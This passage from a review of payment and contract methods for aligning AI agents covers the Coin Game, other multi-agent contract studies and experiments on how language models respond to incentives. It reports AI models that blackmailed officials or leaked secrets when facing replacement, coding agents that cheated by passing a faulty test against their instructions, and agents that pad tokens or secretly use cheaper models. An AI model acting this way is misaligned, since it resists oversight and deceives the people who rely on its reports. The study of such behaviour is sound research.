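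In a long game, the payments that make a policy dominant depend on the other agents' current moves and on everything they might do later. A network that set these payments exactly would need the other agents' whole policies as input. Ivanov and colleagues simplify the problem by choosing at random, at the start of each training episode, whether each agent will follow every recommendation or ignore the principal and act selfishly. The principal then learns what to pay an agent for each combination of followers and non-followers among the others. The payment equals what the agent gives up by taking the recommended action instead of its favorite one.

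The argument for the shortcut is that only two policies are worth considering, always following the recommendations and never following them, because an agent earns the same from either in equilibrium. But an agent could also follow some recommendations and ignore others, and the principal isn't trained for that.

### The Coin Game

The main experiment uses the Coin Game, a standard test of cooperation between learning agents. A red agent and a blue agent move around a 7×7 grid for 50 steps and pick up red and blue coins. An agent earns 1 for a coin of its own color and 0.2 for a coin of the other color. The pair earns most when each agent leaves the other's coins alone, but a selfish agent takes whatever it can reach. The principal tries to maximize social welfare, meaning the agents' combined reward before payments. Its secondary aim is to keep payments low, and a unit of payment counts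 a tenth as much as a unit of welfare.

An exact best response is too hard to calculate here, so in the validation phase Ivanov and colleagues trained two new agents from scratch. Each new agent saw the principal's recommendation and received a payment for following it. The principal had no access to these agents' values and relied on the estimates from its own training.

Welfare came close to that of fully cooperative agents, with payments of just above 30 percent of welfare. The new agents followed the recommendations in about 80 to 90 percent of states, and their departures did little harm. Ivanov and colleagues also tried a simpler scheme in which the principal pays each agent a fixed fraction of whatever the other earns. With the same total budget, this scheme produced clearly lower welfare. The principal pays an agent for every coin the other collects, including coins the agent could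 never have reached, so too little of the budget is left for when the agent is tempted to take the other's coin.

They also checked whether the agents could have done better by ignoring the recommendations. They held one agent's policy fixed and compared what the other earned under its own learned policy and under the recommended one. It earned about the same either way, whether the fixed agent followed the recommendations or used the policy it had learned. This is good evidence of an approximate equilibrium, but weaker evidence of dominance, which requires the recommended policy to be best against every possible opponent.

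On a smaller 3×3 grid with 20 steps, the method failed at first. Payments of about 30 percent of welfare again appeared to be enough during training, but the new agents fell short of full cooperation, and the method did no better than the fixed fraction. The recommended policy was still about as good as any other against an opponent that followed the recommendations, but the agents found policies that earned 5 to 10 percent more than it did against the opponents that had actually developed. Ivanov and colleagues suspect that the training shortcut caused the failure.

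To nudge the agents, they then raised the payments by 10 percent of welfare, and gave the fixed-fraction scheme the same increase. This time their method reached full cooperation, but the fixed-fraction scheme did not. The agents followed about 90 percent of recommendations, up from 80, and no longer found policies clearly better than the recommended one.

Surprisingly, the method failed on the easier grid. Perhaps the contracts on the large grid had the same flaw, but the new agents did not learn well enough to exploit it. If so, better learners might need larger payments there as well. The size of the nudge is also less principled than Proposition 4.1 suggests, because Ivanov and colleagues chose it after seeing the contracts fail instead of calculating it from a known limit on the errors, as the proposition does.

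### What the comparison leaves out

The fixed-fraction scheme simplifies a method from *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023). In the original, one of the agents proposes a contract before the game starts, rather than an outside principal. The contract moves reward between the agents under certain conditions, and it takes effect only if all the others accept. The researchers write the conditions by hand for each game, and the agents learn only how much reward to move. In a game called Cleanup, for example, apples grow only if someone cleans a nearby river, and the contract moves reward from the other agents to the cleaner for each piece of waste removed.

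Such contracts can include fines, which limited liability rules out in Ivanov and colleagues' setting. Fines can make cooperation much cheaper to achieve. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, suppose a lone defector has to pay the cooperator 2.01. Against a cooperator, an agent then earns 3 by cooperating and 1.99 by defecting. Against a defector, it earns 2.01 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. Cooperating is strictly better in both cases, and nobody pays anything when both agents cooperate, whereas the outside principal has to pay 2. Both agents would also accept the contract, since they get 3 each with it and 2 each without it.

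A similar contract for the Coin Game could fine an agent for taking the other's coin. Ivanov and colleagues did not test one because they wanted a baseline that needs no knowledge of the game. Their result shows that well-aimed payments beat a flat share of the same size, but not that their method beats the one by Christoffersen and colleagues. Christoffersen and colleagues also tested their method more widely, on groups of two, four and eight agents. In the more complex games, it did at least as well as a single controller trained to run all the agents, except in one two-agent game with little conflict to resolve. They regard the hand-written conditions as an obstacle to larger applications, where learned payments should have the advantage.

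The tree experiment tests hidden actions with only one agent. The Coin Game has two agents but no hidden actions, so neither experiment tests hidden actions with several agents. *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) later used the Coin Game to study fairness between agents. The game still provides little evidence about large groups, where a principal may also have to decide how many agents to hire.

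In *Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Molina Concha, Park and colleagues (2026) let the principal choose both the recruits and their contracts. Their version of Cleanup starts with five agents that harvest apples. The principal can recruit up to five cleaners and pay them from a tax on the harvest. The harvesters must end up no worse off than before, and the cleaners must at least break even. The principal picks a number of recruits and a tax rate, trains all the agents under that arrangement, and uses the results to decide what to try next.

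After 20 such trials, the best arrangement had five cleaners and a tax rate of only 0.04. Each harvester's return rose from about 30 to 50, while the cleaners earned 0.28, barely above the minimum. The principal never needs to see the agents' values, which avoids a main limitation of Ivanov and colleagues' method. But it must retrain the whole group for every contract it tries, so it can search only among very simple ones. Here the contract was two numbers fixed for the entire game, rather than a new contract in every state.

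## When payments would align AI agents

Most ways of aligning an AI agent change its training or instructions, so only someone who controls the agent can use them. The strongest argument for the method of Ivanov and colleagues is that payments don't require this control, although the published algorithm does use the agents' values while it learns what to offer. The method also lets the principal see how much it must pay for cooperation and decide whether that is worth it. In the Coin Game, near-full cooperation required payments of about 30 percent of welfare.

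Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) make a broader case for the economic view in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*. A supervisor program that delegates subtasks to other language models faces an employer's problem if those models have information it lacks and goals that conflict with its own. The models nearly always have such information, because each has its own prompt, tools and documents, and a supervisor that checked everything would gain little by delegating. As evidence of conflicting goals, the researchers cite tests in which models facing replacement blackmailed officials or leaked secrets. They answer the objection that language models aren't rational by arguing that developers train them to optimize an objective, so the assumption of rationality may suit models better than it suits people.

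That reply is incomplete, because a model can optimize something without wanting anything a principal can pay. Ivanov and colleagues measure payments in the same units as the agent's own reward, so a large enough payment outweighs any loss of that reward. If a model's aim is to avoid being replaced, it is unclear what a principal could pay it. Rauba and colleagues concede that a "contract" with a language model is ill-defined. Payments work better for an agent whose owner wants money, since the owner can instruct or train it to include them in its objective. Even then, the result depends on what the payer can measure, what it knows about the agent, how the agent responds to pay, and what the payer wants.

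### Measuring what the payer wants

The principal in a principal-agent MDP knows what every outcome is worth. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that real contracts are usually incomplete, and perhaps have to be, because nobody can specify the right behavior for every contingency. Reward functions likewise fail to capture everything people value. Contracts between people still work because an external structure supports them and fills in what they leave out. The paper proposes building AI that can fill such gaps as people do. Computing the payments more precisely would not help, because they would still be based on an incomplete account of what people value.

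A small change to the three-state example shows how serious this problem can be. Suppose that in a last state the agent has a third action, which costs 0.1 and produces a fake L with probability 0.9. The principal can't tell the fake from a real L, but the fake is worth nothing. At the usual payment of 1, the agent earns 0.8 by faking and 0.1 by working honestly. No other payment would make honest work the better choice, because faking produces the same record at a lower cost.

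Ordinary pricing has a similar flaw. Sreenivas and Larson (2026) note in *Contracting for LLM Delegation* that many AI services charge by the token, a word or piece of a word that the model processes. An agent paid this way gains by being long-winded, overthinking easy problems, or secretly using a cheaper model.

Agents also game measures when no money is involved. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Sumer Vaid gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. Agents could honestly submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault, but some cheated by writing code to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade. When working alone, 7 percent of agents cheated, but 33 percent of those in teams cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in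 the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When agents working alone received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. The sentence offered no reward, but like a contract, it specified what would count.

The principal can make faking less profitable by checking results in several ways. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, points out that if each of two independent checks catches half of all false claims, only a quarter get past both. In the example above, faking would then earn the agent 0.9 × 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.125 at a payment of 1, still slightly more than honest work. Raising the payment to 1.04 makes honest work the better choice and leaves the principal only about 0.04 worse off than if faking were impossible, plus the cost of the checks. Gaming can therefore be cheap to prevent if the checks are independent and the principal knows which fakes to look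 for.

### Knowing what the agent wants and believes

A contract that pays for the right outcome can still fail if the principal misjudges the agent. Nudging was introduced to handle errors about the agent's costs. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* deals instead with the agent's own errors about how the task works. The principal knows the true probabilities, but the agent chooses its actions using its own estimates. The contract therefore has to look attractive under the agent's beliefs, while its real cost depends on the true probabilities.

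Elif Yılmaz and colleagues compared the best contracts with and without this mismatch on 20 small random tasks, each with five states, three actions and three steps. With a mismatch, the principal promised more in total across all possible outcomes but paid less and ended up better off, while the agent earned less than it expected.

Promises can rise while payments fall if the agent holds a mistaken belief. Suppose that, in a last state of the three-state example, the agent wrongly believes that effort has a 10 percent chance of producing a third outcome, Z, which never occurs. If the principal promises 8 for Z and nothing for L, the agent expects 0.1 × 8 = 0.8, which just covers its cost, so it works for free. (The experiment capped each payment at 2, which ruled out promises this large.) A principal that knows more than the agent can therefore exploit the agent's mistake to get the behavior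 it wants, at least until the agent corrects it.

The principal usually has to discover the agent's beliefs first. In a second experiment, it started with 300 candidate models of those beliefs, all treated as equally likely. In each of 200 episodes, it picked a candidate at random according to the current probabilities and offered the contract that would be best if that candidate were right. It then watched what the agent did and raised the probability of the candidates that predicted those actions.

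The principal converged on the agent's true model when that model was among the candidates and episodes had three steps. With one step per episode, the principal sometimes settled partly on wrong models, because the agent rarely visited the situations that would have distinguished the models. When the true model was not among the candidates, convergence was not guaranteed. Small errors about the agent's beliefs could also cause large losses, much as small errors about its costs do.

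The principal in these experiments sees every action and knows what each one costs the agent. This makes learning much easier than in the setting contracts are meant for, where the principal sees only outcomes and can't tell whether a bad one came from low effort, a mistake or bad luck. Yılmaz and colleagues leave hidden actions to future work.

### Exploiting an agent that learns slowly

The theory assumes that an agent responds at once to its current contract. Many learning programs respond to past results instead, and a principal can exploit the delay. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that achieve "no regret", meaning that over a long period they do about as well, on average, as if they had always taken the best single action. When each job either succeeds or fails, the principal does best against such an agent by paying a fixed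 share of the proceeds for a while and then paying nothing. The agent then "free-falls" through its actions, from harder work to easier work, and the principal gets the results without paying for them.

The website example from the beginning shows the effect. Action 2 costs the designer 1 and brings in 4 on average, while action 3 costs 2 and brings in 6. Suppose the designer always picks the action that would have earned it the most in total so far, and breaks ties in the owner's favor.

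- For 100 rounds, the owner pays half the proceeds. Actions 2 and 3 both earn the designer 1 per round, so it takes action 3, and the owner keeps 3 per round.
- The owner then stops paying. The designer drops to action 2, which still has a total of 100 in its favor. Each unpaid round reduces that total by 1, so the designer works for another 100 rounds, and the owner keeps 4 per round.

The owner averages 3.5 per round, compared with 3 from the best fixed share. The designer ends with nothing, but it has no regret because no single action would have earned it more over the 200 rounds. Guruganesh and colleagues also find cases in which such a scheme leaves both sides better off than the best fixed contract.

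This trick wouldn't work on the kind of agent Ivanov and colleagues assume, because it looks at the current offer and would stop working as soon as the pay stopped. But their tests don't show how agents that learn more slowly would fare against a principal that tries to exploit them.

### How language models respond to payments

A developer can get a language model to respond to payments by training it on them, so that higher-paid behavior becomes more likely, or by stating in the prompt what each choice pays. Ivanov and colleagues trained their agents, which were small networks, but most experiments with language models use prompts.

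*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, where selfish play hurts everyone. The models were told to maximize their own points. The study compared several arrangements that can make cooperation worthwhile. In the contract arrangement, each model proposed payments between the players. The models then voted on the proposals, and the winner took effect if every player accepted it. In the table, 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The last column shows results for a simulated population in which better-scoring models become more common.

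| Arrangement | Average score | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| New partners each round, with a record of their past play | 0.23 to 0.32 | not calculated |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| A mediator that can play on the models' behalf | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts did best, even though in theory repeated play and mediators can sustain cooperation just as well. One reason is that a single good proposal was often enough, because the right choice was easy to see once it had passed. In the three-player game of contributing to a shared pot, 94 percent of proposals would have made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the others did. But the gains were uneven. One version of Gemini 3 Flash averaged 1.14, more than full cooperation would give it, while the older GPT-4o averaged 0.45.

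This is good evidence that language models can understand and use contracts. It is weaker evidence for Ivanov and colleagues' method, because the players paid each other, the payments depended on visible actions, and each game lasted one round. The setting is closer to Christoffersen and colleagues', except that the models wrote the terms themselves.

#### Hidden effort

Sreenivas and Larson bring back the hidden action. Their agent secretly chooses which of two language models to use on a batch of questions and how many tokens to spend. The principal sees only the quality of the answers and pays a share α of their value. Quality rises with the number of tokens x but levels off:

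quality = M·(1 − e^(−kx))

M is the model's maximum performance, and k is how quickly the model approaches it as the agent spends more tokens. If each token costs c, the agent spends nothing until its share exceeds c/(Mk). With only one model available, the principal's best offer is the square root of that threshold, so a threshold of 4 percent makes the best offer 20 percent. With two models, there is usually a higher share at which the agent switches from the cheaper model to the better one.

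Sreenivas and Larson fitted these curves to real models answering mathematics and general-knowledge questions, then let a learning algorithm play the agent for 2,000 rounds. With two Llama models on the mathematics questions, the theory predicted a switch at a share of 0.37, and the algorithm switched at 0.41. For most other pairs, the switch came within about 10 to 15 percent of the prediction. But the agent that learned to respond to pay was a simple algorithm for choosing among options, which used the language models only as tools. Its inputs were also designed to match the shape of the theoretical solution, although a version without those inputs showed similar trends more slowly. When they instead prompted a stronger language model to make the choices, it mostly picked the right model but not the right number of tokens.

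#### Helping a teammate

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) studies a case where an agent's effort benefits someone else. Two agents each choose among several options. One of each agent's options is secretly unsafe, and only the agent's teammate can find out which. An agent can earn 0.35 by answering an easy question, or give that up and pay a fee to check its teammate's options.

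In one test, a scripted teammate ensured that the team always succeeded if the agent checked. Success was worth 1 in total, and an agent should check only if its share of this is greater than 0.35 plus the fee. Malenfant varied the share and the fee over 3,015 decisions per model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra switched to checking at shares that differed from the predicted threshold by an average of 0.013, 0.030 and 0.024, respectively. GPT-5.6 Sol never checked when its share was 0.05 below the threshold and always checked when it was 0.05 above.

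Anthropic's Fable 5, by contrast, checked in 98 percent of the cases where checking would lose it points, and Opus 4.8 did in 46 percent. Both could correctly identify which choice earned more points. In their explanations, they sometimes acknowledged the loss and put the teammate's safety first. A principal that assumed these models were purely self-interested would pay them for help they would have given anyway.

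But Fable 5 was not generous in the full game with another model as teammate. It checked 56 percent of the time when checking was free and only 6 percent when the fee was 0.15. So a model's response to payments in one setting poorly predicts its response in another.

#### Telling and training

Su argues that responsiveness has to be measured by changing one incentive at a time. In a trial with 60 office-style tasks, telling a model that its bonus and continued employment depended on success made no detectable difference to its success rate, which went from 90 to 87 percent. This was a weak test because the model already solved every task in three of the four categories and was never paid. The result is also consistent with the experiments above. Those prompts told models to collect points and gave them a real choice between ways of earning them, while in this trial the model could only try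 harder at something it was already trying to do.

Training on the payments should make agents more responsive, but it also makes them better at finding shortcuts. Malenfant automatically optimized the models' prompts for the game's score, a mild form of training that leaves the models' weights unchanged. With Muse Spark 1.1, team success rose from 22 to 100 percent while checking fell from 51 percent to almost zero. The optimized prompts relied on a pattern in the game, in which the most attractive option was always the unsafe one. Removing the pattern reduced success to 12.5 percent, and reversing it reduced success to zero. With its original prompt, the model reached 89 and 100 percent in those two versions.

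Selection in *CoopEval* had the opposite effect, raising cooperation to nearly 100 percent. Its contracts paid for the cooperative actions themselves, so a player that got better at earning points also cooperated more. Malenfant's score instead rewarded a team result that agents could reach without helping each other. To remedy this, he rewarded a check only if it improved the result in every version of the hidden facts, so that no fixed rule could replace it. Models given prompts trained this way kept checking when the pattern changed, although the smaller ones still often failed to use what they were told.

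### What the payer is after

Payments that work advance the payer's goal, whatever it is. In Ivanov and colleagues' Coin Game, the principal's goal was to maximize the agents' combined welfare. Tłuczek and colleagues ask what happens when the principal keeps part of the proceeds for itself. In their version of the game, the principal offers both agents the same share of the value of the coins they collect. The agents differ in skill, lose a little reward with each move, and can refuse the offer. The principal and both agents learn at the same time.

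| Principal | Combined wealth | Wealth of the poorest party |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizes its own income | 3.4 | −0.2 |
| Also penalizes inequality | 45.5 | 14.7 |
| Always pays two-thirds | 45.5 | 11.2 |

The system collapsed under the greedy principal, which tended to offer agents barely enough to cover their costs. Those offers gave the agents little reason to explore or improve. The principal was also left with almost nothing to keep, so the collapse reflects poor learning as well as greed. A principal that penalized differences in wealth, including its own, avoided the collapse, as did one that always paid two-thirds and learned nothing. The learned contracts mainly improved how evenly the parties shared the proceeds.

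In a second game, where agents gather materials, trade and build houses, a greedy principal did less damage than in the first. Combined wealth was 134 with the greedy principal and 181 with the fixed share. With the inequality penalty, it ranged from 152 to 306 depending on the penalty's size, and the best setting varied a lot between runs. A principal that cared only about equality would not work either, because it can achieve perfect equality by making offers that everyone refuses, which leaves all parties with nothing.

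A principal may want agents to cooperate in ways that harm others. Tewolde and colleagues warn that agents can cooperate at the expense of outsiders, as companies do when they fix prices. A contract that stops two sellers from undercutting each other solves a Prisoner's Dilemma from the sellers' point of view.

### Paid behavior and values

In the model of Ivanov and colleagues, a payment changes which action is best for the agent without changing the agent's goal. If the principal stops paying in the three-state example, the agent immediately goes back to idling. The learners that Guruganesh and colleagues study keep taking the paid action for a while, but only because past payments still count in their cumulative rewards.

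The evidence on payments concerns the first kind of change, in what agents do while a payment or score is in force. Fable 5 helped although it lost out by doing so, which is closer to the second kind, but this behavior came from how Anthropic made the model, not from a contract. An owner who trains an agent on payments might also change its goals. Malenfant's prompts give reason for caution, because Muse Spark, after being scored on teamwork, retained a rule about which option to avoid and followed it even when that led the team to fail.
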